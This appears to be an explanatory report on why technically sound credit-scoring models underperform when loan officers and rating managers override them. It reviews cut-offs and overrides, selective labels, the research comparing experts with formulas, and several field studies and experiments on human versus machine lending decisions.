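# Why sound credit models underperform when loan officers use them

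## How a credit model's output becomes a lending decision

Credit scoring uses statistics to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a loan. A lender fits a model to the records of past borrowers and applies it to a new applicant. The model produces a number that helps the lender decide whether to lend, how much, and at what interest rate. The number may be a score, which places the applicant on a scale from riskier to safer, or a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that the borrower will fail to repay within a set period. Banks use such models for credit cards, car loans, mortgages and loans to firms.

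For many loans, a loan officer, credit analyst or committee reads the model's output and then decides. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), a paper on AI-assisted decisions, gives two reasons why institutions keep a person in this role: law and liability often require it, and the person may know something the model does not. The paper also notes that prediction tools have often disappointed in practice, including in courts and hospitals, and attributes this to how people handle the predictions rather than to the predictions themselves. This report uses the term "model-to-institution translation failure" for the loss that arises when people who use a model make worse decisions than its accuracy would allow.

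### One application, step by step

Suppose a bakery asks its bank for $250,000 to open a second shop. Someone first has to enter the facts, which for a firm come mostly from its financial statements. For an American car buyer, the dealer's finance agent usually sends the lender the buyer's address, income and housing costs, details of the car, and the proposed loan terms (Khoei, 2025, *When Models Fail*). The lender then adds a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects payment histories.

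People can affect a credit model's output by changing the figures entered into it. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, studied commercial loans at a large US bank where managers could change figures in a borrower's balance sheet, for instance by using the bank's own valuation of the borrower's property. The researchers could not observe these changes in their data.

The next step is to score the applicant. The classic method is the scorecard, which *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) explains. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at US banks, wrote the text for its examiners in 2007. To build a scorecard, developers take a sample of past applications, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applications. They look for the characteristics that separate good accounts from bad ones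 and assign points to each possible answer. The applicant's score is the sum of their points.

The loan officer handling the bakery's application cannot change the points and normally cannot move the cut-off, the score or probability of default at which the lender's rule switches from approval to rejection. Management sets the cut-off by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. Some lenders use a band instead of a single cut-off and refer everyone inside it to a person. Others use two scores with a cut-off for each, which leaves no clear decision for applicants who pass one and fail the other.

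Software then often sorts the applications. *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, lists four results: automatic approval, automatic decline, recommended approval and recommended decline. Recommendations generally go to a member of staff. Khoei explains that at car lenders, an application goes to an analyst when its terms fall outside the limits for automatic approval or its data are incomplete or inconsistent. The analyst does not see everything that drove the system's recommendation and assesses the application afresh, using the lender's guidelines and personal judgment. The analyst can also approve on condition that the buyer finds a guarantor, puts down more money or picks a cheaper car.

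Commercial lenders often have someone other than the officer who brought in the customer set the final rating. At the bank that Harding and Vasconcelos studied, the scorecard produced a preliminary rating from 1 (safest) to 15 (riskiest), which a rating manager could then adjust. Bankers call this adjustment "notching". The data cover 37,449 ratings of 4,414 firms between 2010 and 2018, and the most common rating was 9. Of the loans with a preliminary 9, managers left 7,671 unchanged, moved 3,133 to 10 or 11, and moved 1,304 to 8 or 7. They therefore changed more than a third of these ratings, and moved loans to a riskier rating more than twice as often as to a safer one. Harding and Vasconcelos attribute this difference to the division of labour, since the bank judges rating managers by how much risk it takes on and loan officers by how many deals they make.

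An override is a staff decision that departs from what the model or the cut-off recommends. A low-side override approves an applicant who fails the cut-off, and a high-side override rejects one who passes it.

A loan officer's decision may need further approval, and anyone at a later level can overturn it. The FDIC's *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024), conducted in 2022, found that 89% of small banks and 85% of large ones let the first decision-maker approve a $25,000 loan alone. The shares fell to 43% and 58% for a $250,000 loan, and to 12% and 32% for a $1 million loan. At 73% of banks, large or complicated loans went through three or more levels of approval. A board member or the whole board helped approve some small-business loans at 62% of small banks, compared with 9% of large banks.

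The bakery then either repays the loan as agreed or doesn't, but default records may not show which. Harding and Vasconcelos's data contain only 359 defaults, a rate below 1%, partly because commercial lenders so often renegotiate loan terms. A bad approval may therefore appear years later as a longer repayment schedule rather than as a default.

### Which loans still reach a person

According to the OCC, lenders decide most applications for unsecured consumer credit automatically, while loans with collateral usually get some manual review because someone has to consider what the collateral is worth. For US mortgages, the systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, either accept an application or flag it for manual underwriting.

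Car lenders vary widely in how much they automate lending decisions. In Khoei's data on loans bundled into securities, Capital One, CarMax and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on automated decisions. Toyota's and Ally's lending arms mixed automated and manual decisions, Nissan's underwrote more than half of its loans by hand, and Fifth Third Bank underwrote all of its loans by hand. Each lender's share of automated decisions hardly changed between 2018 and 2022, so the differences look like lasting choices rather than stages in a transition.

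Lending to small firms remained largely manual in 2022. In the FDIC's survey, 46% of large banks and 9% of small ones used a credit-scoring model to automate at least part of the process. Among large banks, 28% would automatically approve a loan of $25,000, 11% would do so for $250,000, and 1% for $1 million or more. The FDIC reports that fewer than one in thirty banks overall approved any such loans automatically. Automation may well have spread since then.

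Loan officers review the large loans, the ones with collateral, and the ones the software could not classify. A lender may have tested its model on all applicants and found it excellent, yet still not know much about how it performs on the minority that officers see.

### What "technically sound" means

A model can be good at ranking borrowers, so that those with worse scores default more often than those with better ones. It can also be well calibrated, so that predicted default rates match observed ones. For example, about 5% of loans with a PD of 5% default.

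A model can rank borrowers correctly and still be poorly calibrated. If all its PDs were half of what they should be, the borrowers would still be in the same order. The FDIC notes that most scores do little more than rank, and that the same score can correspond to different default rates at different banks. In its example, a credit bureau's chart shows that 1 in 20 people with a certain score become bad accounts, but a bank using the chart finds 5 in 20. The bank's riskier applicants may still have worse scores, in which case the scores would pass a check that default rates rise as scores worsen. But the bank would be lending at a 25% risk while believing the risk was 5%.

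Here, a technically sound model ranks borrowers well on loans that its developers did not use to build it, and its PDs match the default rates among the lender's own applicants. This standard is demanding, and models can stop meeting it as the economy or the customers change. Even when a model meets it, its estimate of a given PD may be imprecise, which statisticians express with confidence and prediction intervals. Someone at the bank may also have relevant information that the model does not use. A calibrated PD of 8% means that about 8% of the borrowers assigned that PD default, but some of them can be much riskier than others.

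### The break-even default rate

Where should the cut-off lie? Take a loan of 100 that earns the bank 5 if the borrower repays and loses it 60 if the borrower defaults. (For the bakery's $250,000, that would be a gain of $12,500 or a loss of $150,000.) Write *p* for the PD. The expected profit is

5 × (1 − *p*) − 60 × *p* = 5 − 65*p*

and this equals zero when *p* = 5/65, or about 7.7%. Below that the loan makes money on average, and above it the loan loses money. Put another way, it takes twelve repaid loans to make up for one default, so the bank breaks even when one borrower in thirteen defaults.

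A bank should turn down a bakery with a PD of 8% if the PD is all the information it has, even though the bakery will very probably repay. An officer who approves many such borrowers will see about eleven out of twelve repay, and may reasonably feel vindicated while losing money for the bank. The threshold depends only on the payoffs. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment with loan specialists, a correct approval and a correct denial earned the same bonus, so the best threshold based on the model's signal alone was 50%.

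The break-even PD of 7.7% also depends on the margin of 5 and the loss of 60, and a default model doesn't estimate either. If good collateral cuts the loss from 60 to 40, the break-even PD rises to 5/45, or 11.1%. If competition instead cuts the margin from 5 to 3, it falls to 3/63, or 4.8%. The FDIC notes that credit scores are generally poor at predicting the size of a loss. An officer who knows that the bakery's ovens would fetch a good price could therefore approve the loan at a PD of 10% without disputing the model.

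### Hard and soft information

Economists distinguish hard information from soft information, and the FDIC takes its definitions of both from the economists Liberti and Petersen. Hard information, such as a credit score, is quantitative, easy to store and easy to pass on to someone who has never met the borrower. Soft information is difficult to sum up in a number and loses much of its value outside the setting in which someone gathered it. When the baker meets the loan officer to explain the plan for the second shop, most of what the officer learns is soft information.

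A subjective impression can be turned into data. The bank in Harding and Vasconcelos's study asked how a firm's management had responded to past downturns and recorded the answer as a letter grade that a computer could process. But the grade is only as accurate as the impression behind it, and it leaves out much of the context.

A bank that relies on hard information can have one person collect the facts and another decide, while one that relies on soft information has to leave both tasks with the same person or a small group. In the FDIC's survey, decision-makers met the applicant at some level of approval in 89% of small banks and 39% of large ones. For loans of $25,000, 81% of small banks considered a loan officer's assessment in most or all cases, compared with 44% of large banks.

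Overrides can also rest on grounds other than soft information. The underwriting chapter of the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) classifies overrides by their grounds. In an informational override, the lender has learned something that the score leaves out, such as a signed contract to supply a local hospital, which would count in the bakery's favour. In a policy override, management has made a special rule for some type of application, so the officer may have no discretion. An intuitional override rests on judgment alone, such as a feeling that the baker is a solid sort of person.

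### The same fifty overrides, twice

Suppose that 100 firms apply and the model gives each an 8% probability of default, just above the 7.7% cut-off for approval. The model is perfectly calibrated, so eight of them would default. Fifty of the firms default at a rate of 4% and the other fifty at 12%, but the model cannot distinguish between the two groups.

Suppose an officer makes fifty low-side overrides. If the officer picks the safer half of the firms, two default and 48 repay, so the bank gains 48 × 5 − 2 × 60 = 120. If the officer picks the riskier half, six default and 44 repay, and the result is 44 × 5 − 6 × 60 = −140, a loss. Picking fifty firms at random would lose the bank about 10 on average.

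The model and the number of overrides are the same in each case. The usual statistic, the low-side override rate, is also the same, because it divides approvals below the cut-off by all applicants below the cut-off, which gives 50% every time. The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score". This is a fair warning about control, since a bank that ignores its cut-off half the time cannot easily say what risk it is taking. But frequent overrides need not have the same effect on profit as having no cut-off. That effect depends on whether the officer can separate the 4% firms from the 12% firms, which a count of overrides does not measure.

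Expected profit near the cut-off is close to zero by construction, so in this example, approving all 100 firms instead of rejecting them all changes expected profit by only 20. Choosing which of those firms to approve can raise or lower profit by much more.

### Rejected applicants leave no trace

A bank sees repayment only for the loans it made, so it is hard to settle the matter by looking at who repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

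| Applicant's PD | Officer's decision | What the bank later learns |
|---|---|---|
| Below the cut-off PD | Approve | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Below the cut-off PD | Reject (high-side override) | Nothing |
| Above the cut-off PD | Approve (low-side override) | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Above the cut-off PD | Reject | Nothing |

When an officer approves an applicant who scores below the cut-off (a low-side override) and the borrower defaults, the bank can trace the loss to that officer. When an officer wrongly rejects an applicant who passes the cut-off (a high-side override), there is no loss to trace because the loan was never made. If an officer rejects fifty such applicants and 12% of them would have defaulted, the officer has saved the bank 140. If only 4% would have defaulted, the officer has cost it 120. In both cases, the bank's files show fifty rejections and no losses.

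An officer's good judgment can spoil the model's calibration if the bank later refits the model using only the loans it made. In the earlier example, the officer approved the fifty safer firms, so the bank would have fifty records for firms of this type, with a default rate of 4%. The refitted model would give every such firm a PD of 4%, and all 100 would clear the cut-off next time. Without the officer's selection, the bank would lose 20 on the group. The FDIC raises a related concern that overrides can seriously compromise both a model's results and later attempts to validate it.

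Developers try to fill the gap by estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved, a procedure called reject inference. It helps only as far as its assumptions hold, and checking them requires the missing outcomes. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study*, a trade summary of the regulator's research, reports that some high-volume lenders gathered this evidence by approving every applicant for a short period and giving very low credit limits to those they would otherwise have rejected. The FDIC considers this kind of lending too expensive, and possibly harmful, if its only purpose is to improve a model. Borrowers' conduct with a tiny credit limit is also an imperfect guide to how they would handle $250,000.

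So a bank can own a technically sound model, watch its officers depart from it every day, and be unable to tell from its own books whether they are helping. There are four main positions on where the fault lies when such a model fails to improve lending:

- Officers' departures mostly replace a good estimate with a worse one, so the lender should hold them to the model.
- Officers know things about borrowers that the model cannot capture, so the lender loses money when it stops them from acting on that knowledge.
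- Officers misread the model's output, and above all its uncertainty, so even those who want to use it well go wrong.
- Pay and careers reward officers for ignoring the model or bending it, so the lender will get poor decisions however well they understand it.

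## The case for holding loan officers to the model

Lenders who want their officers to follow the model can cite seventy years of research comparing experts with formulas. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of a simple statistical rule, such as whether a student would do well or a parolee would reoffend. The rule matched or beat the experts in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviewed 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Depending on the threshold for a clear difference, the rules were more accurate in a third to almost half of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties.

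The rules that beat experts were often crude. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a formula can beat experts even if it gives every relevant fact the same weight. People tend to know which facts matter and in which direction, but they combine them badly. A credit scorecard is more refined than Dawes's formula because its points are fitted to thousands of past loans.

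Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula may give a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. The lending equivalent is the informational override, as when the officer knows about the bakery's signed contract with a hospital. But people see such exceptions too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, reviewed studies in which clinicians saw a formula's conclusion and could overrule it. The clinicians generally would have done better to follow the formula. Loan officers sometimes have important information the model lacks, but they cannot reliably tell when they do, so a lender may still want to stop them from acting on it.

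### Why consistency pays

Suppose that 100 firms with a 4% probability of default and 100 with a 12% probability apply for loans, and that the facts on file are enough to tell the two groups apart. As before, a repaid loan earns the bank 5 and a default costs it 60. A rule that approves the first group and rejects the second earns an expected 240. An officer might agree with the rule about which firms are safe, but decide the other way in one case out of five because of tiredness, mood or the previous applicant. The officer then approves 80 safe firms, which earn an expected 192, and 20 risky ones, which lose an expected 56, so the bank makes 136 instead of 240.

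The officer in this example has no mistaken beliefs or bias, so the whole loss comes from treating like cases differently, which a formula cannot do. For the same reason, a statistical model of an expert can outperform the expert. Lewis Goldberg, in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), fitted a formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 psychologists. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists themselves, because they captured each psychologist's general policy without the lapses.

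This argument assumes that an officer's departures from habit are noise. If the officer departs from habit because of something learned about the borrower, a copy loses that information. When Robert Libby ran Goldberg's test on 43 loan officers in 1976, asking them to predict business failures from financial ratios, the officers tended to beat their copies. Goldberg replied that a few extreme ratios had made the copies less accurate, and that most of the copies beat the officers once he rescaled the data.

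At least some of the variation among real lending decisions looks like noise. Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018), in *Making sense of soft information*, studied a credit union's internal reports and found that soft information led to worse loans when officers were busy, before weekends and around national holidays. An approaching weekend seems unlikely to give an officer any information about a borrower. At a large Chinese bank, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion*, found that officers with limited attention were more likely to reject applicants of low social and economic status without a careful review.

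### A randomised test in car lending

Comparing lenders that use algorithms with lenders that don't is of limited use because the two may attract different borrowers. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) avoided this problem by using data from an experiment run by a large US car lender. In 2013 the lender introduced a system that could replace its human underwriters entirely. It kept the underwriters and randomly assigned each application, with equal odds, to one of them or to the system. The experiment covered about 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships, which led to about 140,000 loans.

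The underwriters followed guidelines that sorted applicants into risk tiers by credit score, income and other factors, and then set an interest rate to suit the tier. The machine put the risk factors into an ordinary regression equation that the lender had estimated.

Jansen and his co-authors measured profit as the present value of everything the lender got back, minus its initial outlay, as a share of that outlay. Loans underwritten by people earned 26.4%, and the machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points (10.2%) more. The machine's loans also had a default rate 1.6 points (6.8%) lower, even though their interest rates were 0.44 points higher. Higher rates usually go with riskier borrowers, so the machine seems to have been better at both choosing and pricing loans.

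Many of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers had to project their profits. But the result does not depend on those projections, because the machine's advantage was 2.5 points among the 18,887 loans whose full term had passed.

Jansen and colleagues report that people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans in this experiment. As loans became riskier and more complex, profits on the human-underwritten ones fell while profits on the machine-underwritten ones stayed fairly steady. To measure complexity, the researchers used loans from before the experiment to estimate how far off a default forecast tends to be for each kind of loan, and treated the kinds with larger errors as more complex. The results are evidence against lenders' common defense of manual review, that people are better with awkward cases.

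"Similarly" may overstate how well the underwriters did. The paper's online appendix divides borrowers into nine groups by credit score and by debt relative to income, and the machine's loans were more profitable in every group. The gap was 5.3 points for borrowers with low scores and heavy debts, and 2.6 points for those with high scores and light debts.

The underwriters also made poor decisions where they had an incentive to. For each loan, the dealer could take a rival lender's offer. Lending a high-risk borrower more than 125% of the car's value required an exception and a higher interest rate, which made the offer less attractive. An underwriter who wanted to win the business therefore had a motive to favour risky borrowers whose loans were just under 125%.

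Human-underwritten loans did bunch just under the limit. The borrowers had lower credit scores, heavier debts and more past bankruptcies than the same underwriters' other customers, but they got comparatively low interest rates. On these loans, the machine's profit advantage grew to 7.5 points, and its default rate within three years was about 8 points lower. The researchers checked whether underwriters had inflated the cars' values to get loans under the limit and found no sign of it.

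The underwriters' underperformance may reflect their incentives as well as poor judgement. Indarte (2021), who discussed the paper at a finance conference, noted that they earned about $41 per contract plus a quarterly payment tied to how their loans performed, so their pay partly rewarded volume. Indarte added that complex loans may be easier to manipulate, in which case the gap on those loans might reflect incentives too. The cause matters to a lender thinking of keeping its staff and changing their pay, but not to one choosing between the machine and its current staff, because the machine avoids both problems.

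The experiment's published results on profits, interest rates and defaults cover only the loans that the lender won. Indarte would have liked data on rejected applicants, which would show directly whether the lottery gave people and the machine similar applications.

### How officers use the facts in front of them

The officers in Liu (2020), *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, had less reason to bend the rules. They worked at the headquarters of a Chinese lender that made unsecured loans, averaging about 55,000 yuan ($8,000), to small businesses. They did not look for customers or handle loans after approving them. Their bonuses depended on the revenue from the loans they approved. All borrowers paid nearly the same interest rate, so an officer decided only whether to lend and how much. The lender's software assigned applicants to officers at random.

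Each officer saw 70 recorded facts about the applicant and could also look at photographs of the business and phone the applicant, relatives or co-workers. The lender had no rating algorithm at the time.

Liu separated the two kinds of information in three steps:

1. Liu trained a model to predict repayment from the recorded facts. It used boosted decision trees, which sort borrowers through many yes-or-no questions and can learn that one fact matters only in combination with another. To turn the predictions into loans, Liu took the loan sizes that officers had granted each month and gave the larger ones to the borrowers whom the model ranked as safer.
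2. For each of 28 officers, Liu trained a second model to predict the officer's own decisions from the same facts. The result is a copy of how that officer handles hard information.
3. Liu subtracted the copy's loan size from the one the officer actually granted. The remainder reflects soft information from calls and photographs, mixed with mood and chance.

The remainder was more than noise. When an officer lent more than the copy would have, the loan tended to be more profitable.

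Liu then compared the profit from different ways of setting loan sizes, using 6,776 loans held out from training. Profit is total repayments minus the loan amount, divided by the loan amount.

| How the loan size is set | Profit |
|---|---|
| Officers' actual decisions | 15.6% |
| Copies of the officers, using recorded facts only | 14.0% |
| Linear model of repayment | 13.5% |
| Boosted-tree model of repayment | 21.5% |

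The boosted-tree model would have raised profit by 38%, partly because it used more of the file. When Liu split the recorded facts into 205 variables, the model's predictions used 147 of them, while each officer's decisions used between 25 and 56. The officers may have noticed more than these counts show, because Liu estimated each officer's count with a model fitted only to that officer's loans, a much smaller sample than the boosted-tree model had.

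Officers also combined the facts more simply than the repayment model did. A weighted sum of the variables they used accounts for 83% to 92% of the variation in their modelled decisions, against 66% for the repayment model. Officers mostly added up separate considerations, while the model also captured interactions between them. In Liu's example, a borrower's education may predict risk better in some industries than in others, which a simple sum cannot express.

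The effect on how officers ranked borrowers was severe. Liu inferred their rankings from how much they lent relative to what the borrower had asked for. The lender made a profit of 15% on the tenth of borrowers whom officers ranked lowest, and 17% on the tenth they ranked highest. When the boosted-tree model ranked the borrowers, the figures were −16% and 28%, so the model could identify a group on whom the lender lost money.

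Officers also overreacted to a single alarming number, such as a collapse in cash flow. Such numbers are a warning sign, since 28.1% of the borrowers who defaulted had one, compared with 15.8% of those who did not. But officers ranked these borrowers lower than the model did, and more experienced officers, if anything, overreacted more. The model's advantage did not come only from having more data. A version trained only on past loans overtook the officers in its sixth month, and the models still outperformed the officers when Liu trained each one on a single officer's past loans.

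Liu's results, however, count against the argument from consistency. The copies applied each officer's policy without lapses and still earned less than the officers did. The lender lost more by removing the phone calls than it gained by removing the noise. The linear model did even worse than the copies. Consistency alone was therefore not enough to beat these officers, and the lender needed a model good enough to find the combinations the officers missed.

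Only the officers' 15.6% is an observed profit. The lender never made loans on the model's advice, so Liu had to estimate how borrowers would have repaid loans of a different size. The car lender, by contrast, made real loans using its machine.

### Do lenders distrust algorithms?

A popular explanation for why people overrule good models is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it performs better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their experiments, people forecast things such as how well business students would do, then chose whether to stake a bonus on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts and the right answers were less likely to bet on the model than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them. They seem to have lost more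 confidence in the model after its mistakes than in themselves after their own.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, reports a partial remedy. People were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and it made little difference how tightly the experimenters limited the adjustments. On that evidence, a lender might get officers to accept a model by leaving them a little discretion.

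Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite of aversion in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They asked people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, or how a song would do in the charts. They then gave everyone the same advice, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved their guesses further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail. In the 2015 experiments too, many people who had not seen the model's errors were willing to bet on it.

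It is unclear which of these findings applies to experienced lenders, because most participants were students or people recruited online, with no career in the task. But Logg and colleagues also tested US national security professionals who made forecasts for a living. They gave less weight to the algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. They also gave little weight to advice from other people, which suggests confidence in their own judgement more than distrust of algorithms.

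Loan officers are unusually well placed to see a model fail, because they hear about it when a borrower the model approved defaults, although nobody finds out when it rejects a borrower who would have repaid. But officers learn of defaults months or years after the decision, whereas the laboratory participants learned the answers at once.

The two lending studies can't show whether loan officers override models because they distrust algorithms. Liu's officers had no model, and the car lender's underwriters worked separately from the machine. The rating managers whom Harding and Vasconcelos studied did see a model's rating, and they usually left the most common preliminary ratings unchanged. People who rejected algorithms wholesale would not have done that. Algorithm aversion may explain some overrides, but the case for holding officers to the model doesn't depend on it, because an officer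 who trusts the model and overrules it only for a favourite customer can lose the bank just as much money.

### Beating officers and doing without them

Both lending studies compare a model with officers who work without one. But a bank that already has a model is choosing between using it alone and using it with an officer. An officer can perform much worse than the model when working alone and still be useful alongside it.

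Suppose that a model and an officer each estimate a borrower's risk, that both are right on average, and that the officer's errors have twice the variance of the model's. If their errors are unrelated, the most accurate estimate is a blend that gives the model two-thirds of the weight and the officer one-third. Taking the variance of the model's errors as 1, the variance of the blend's errors is

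(2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 2 = 2/3.

So adding the much weaker forecaster improves on the stronger one alone by a third. The benefit shrinks if the two tend to make the same mistakes, and disappears when the correlation between their errors reaches about 0.7. Neither lending study measured that correlation.

The same arithmetic helps the case for control. An override replaces the model's estimate with the officer's instead of blending the two, which in this example doubles the variance of the errors from 1 to 2. An officer with valuable knowledge may therefore still do harm by overruling the model, if the bank can use that knowledge only by letting the officer decide.

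The evidence may also not extend to other kinds of loans or to economic shocks. Car loans through dealers are fairly standard products, and Indarte asked whether an algorithm would do as well with small-business loans, where soft information counts for more. In an article republished by the World Economic Forum (2014), an economist argued that loan officers added value even at a lender whose automated model used more than 700 data points about each borrower. Models have improved a great deal since then, but officers still have the advantage of talking with the borrower. Liu's loans and the car loans both date from before the pandemic, so neither study shows how a model fitted to normal times performs after a sudden change.

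Liu's own work hints that officers can add something to a good model. In the doctoral dissertation that preceded the paper, Liu ranked officers by how well their soft information predicted repayment, then trained a model only on the best group's loans. That model outperformed one trained on all officers' loans, despite having far fewer loans to learn from. Liu's explanation is that skilled officers choose whom to call after seeing the recorded facts, so their loans reflect some of what they learned, and the model can pick up part of it.

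## The case for letting loan officers depart from the model

Defenders of discretion argue that asking officers what they know and adding their answers to the model's estimate often fails as a substitute for letting them depart from the model. Officers have reason to exaggerate, and they stop gathering information once they can no longer act on it.

The argument starts from relationship lending, in which a lender learns about a borrower through repeated dealings and uses that knowledge to decide on credit. A banker who has handled a bakery's account for ten years may know how the baker coped when the main oven failed just before Christmas, and which of the two partners really runs the business. Such knowledge should matter most for firms that economists call opaque, meaning that outsiders can learn little about them, for instance because they publish no financial statements.

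### Why officers stop finding things out

*Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein, 2002) models what happens to this knowledge in a large organisation. Its example is a loan officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, who gets to know the local firms. An officer who runs a small independent bank can count on having money to lend based on that knowledge. In a large bank, someone higher up may decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and cut Little Rock's funds, which wastes the officer's work. An officer who expects this puts less effort into getting to know local firms.

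The model has two branches with two loan applicants each, and every applicant is equally likely to be good or weak. Suppose the bank has $400,000 and can lend each applicant nothing, $100,000 or $200,000. With Stein's illustrative returns, a good applicant earns the bank $10,000 on a loan of $100,000 and $19,000 on a loan of $200,000, while a weak one earns it $5,000 on a loan of $100,000. The bank therefore earns more by lending $200,000 to a good applicant ($19,000) than by splitting it equally between a good one and a weak one ($15,000).

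Now suppose an independent officer has $200,000 to lend. An officer who cannot tell the applicants apart lends $100,000 to each and earns an expected $15,000. An officer who can tell them apart earns an expected $17,000, or $2,000 more, because half the time one applicant is good and the other is weak, and the officer can lend all the money to the good one.

Learning about them takes effort. Write *e* for the officer's effort and *p*(*e*) for the chance that it succeeds, where each extra hour adds less than the one before. The officer stops where

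*p*′(*e*) = 1/(γΔ)

Here Δ is the gain from knowing the applicants and γ is the weight the officer puts on results relative to effort. The officer stops sooner when Δ is smaller.

Head office reduces the gain from knowing the applicants, Δ, when it moves money between branches. It cannot rely on the officers' reports, because each officer wants more money to lend and will describe both applicants as good. Its own research is rough. It may find that a branch has two good applicants, but it cannot tell a branch with one from a branch with none. If it finds that just one branch has two good applicants, it sends all $400,000 there, and the officer at the other branch has no money with which to act on what they have learned. If head office's research succeeds with probability *q*, the gain falls from Δ to Δ(1 − *q*/4). With *q* = 1, it falls from $2,000 to $1,500.

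Putting the same returns into Stein's formulas shows what is at stake for the bank. The table assumes that head office's research always succeeds.

| Who divides the money between branches | Officers know their applicants | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: each branch keeps $200,000 | Always | $34,000 |
| Head office | Always | $34,750 |
| Head office | Never | $31,750 |

Moving money between branches earns the bank $750 more than leaving them alone if the officers carry on as before, but $2,250 less if they give up altogether. With these numbers, central control leaves the bank better off only if officers still succeed in learning about their applicants more than three-quarters of the time.

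The result reverses when officers can prove their findings. Research then helps win funding for the branch, since an officer can show head office the good news and withhold the bad. In this version of the model, officers do more research in a large bank than they would alone, and the large bank earns more. Stein's example is mortgage lending, where tax returns document the borrower's income. But when knowledge is hard to document, officers in a large bank may spend their effort writing well-supported reports that contain little useful information.

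A strict cut-off should affect officers' effort in much the same way as the head office in Stein's model, although that model has no credit score and its head office moves money around rather than applying a cut-off. If the bank will reject the bakery because its estimated probability of default is 8%, whatever the officer discovers, the officer has no reason to visit. As a result, a bank that has enforced its cut-off for years may find that its officers know nothing that isn't already in the credit model, and mistake this for evidence that it was right to enforce the cut-off.

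Large banks seem to struggle with soft information. Stein reviews studies which found that after a large bank buys a small one, the merged bank tends to lend less to small firms. Other local banks pick up many of the lost loans, so these were probably not just bad loans. But the pattern has several possible explanations, and three studies of how banks divide authority give more direct evidence on the mechanism.

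Liberti (2004), in *Initiative, incentives and soft information*, studied a reorganisation at a foreign bank in Argentina between 1999 and 2001 and used surveys of borrowing firms to measure how hard each officer worked. The published version reports that officers who gained authority put more effort into producing and using soft information. They also relied on it more, relative to hard information, than colleagues who gained less authority or none.

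In *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, Skrastins and Vig studied roughly 2,000 bank branches in India. Branches that became more hierarchical rationed credit, and their loans performed worse. But hierarchy did better in places with a lot of corruption, a reminder that officers can also use discretion for their own benefit. In China, Qian, Strahan and Yang found that banks used soft information less when one branch assessed the risk and a higher-level branch decided whether to approve the loan.

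These studies compare ways of dividing decisions among people. They are good evidence that authority affects effort, but they don't show whether the knowledge that loan officers gather improves on a good credit model.

### A slider for adjusting the model

Costello, Down and Mehta (*Machine + Man*, 2019) ran an experiment on that question with 428 lenders that already used the same machine-learning model. The lenders were suppliers that let customers pay after delivery, an arrangement known as trade credit. They subscribed to Credit2B, which pools suppliers' payment records and combines them with data such as financial statements and bankruptcy filings. Its neural network predicts whether each customer will pay on time, and Credit2B turns the prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line. The suppliers charged no interest on this credit, so they mainly had to decide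 how much to give.

At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders an on-screen slider, with instructions to move it if they had private information about the customer. The slider started at the model's recommended credit line. The other half saw only the recommendation, as before, and neither group knew about the experiment.

The lenders had never followed the model strictly, and the credit they gave differed from its recommendation by 62% on average. But many worked under internal rules that limited such departures, and most needed a Credit2B report to get a loan approved. Moving the slider changed the report itself, so a lender could depart from the model and still have the right paperwork. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, rather than with none. Once the slider was available, deviations from the model rose 18% more among lenders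 who had it than among those who did not.

Lenders with the slider made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, without giving more credit in total. Although they moved credit towards customers with lower scores, their customers paid better over the next two months. The share of current balances that became overdue fell by 13% more than in the control group. Customers' credit scores at Experian, a credit bureau whose scores don't use Credit2B's lending data, rose by two to three points more.

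The improvement came mainly from private firms with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For public companies, and for private firms with a social media account, lenders with the slider did no better than lenders without it. So discretion helped with opaque borrowers, as the theory of relationship lending predicts, but fewer borrowers were opaque than the theory's defenders usually assume. Many small private firms had enough information available for the model to do as well as the lenders.

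Comments in the lenders' files suggest what they knew. In one, a customer promises to pay eventually because the supplier was "cool enough to give us 45 day terms from the get-go". Lenders were more likely to have recorded a comment about a customer when they departed further from the model.

But lenders also departed further from the model for new customers than for old ones, which fits poorly with a theory that their knowledge builds up over time. Lenders said they investigate new customers thoroughly, and the model has few past transactions with these customers to learn from. Part of the lenders' advantage may therefore disappear as the model gathers data on each customer.

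### Worse credit and more sales

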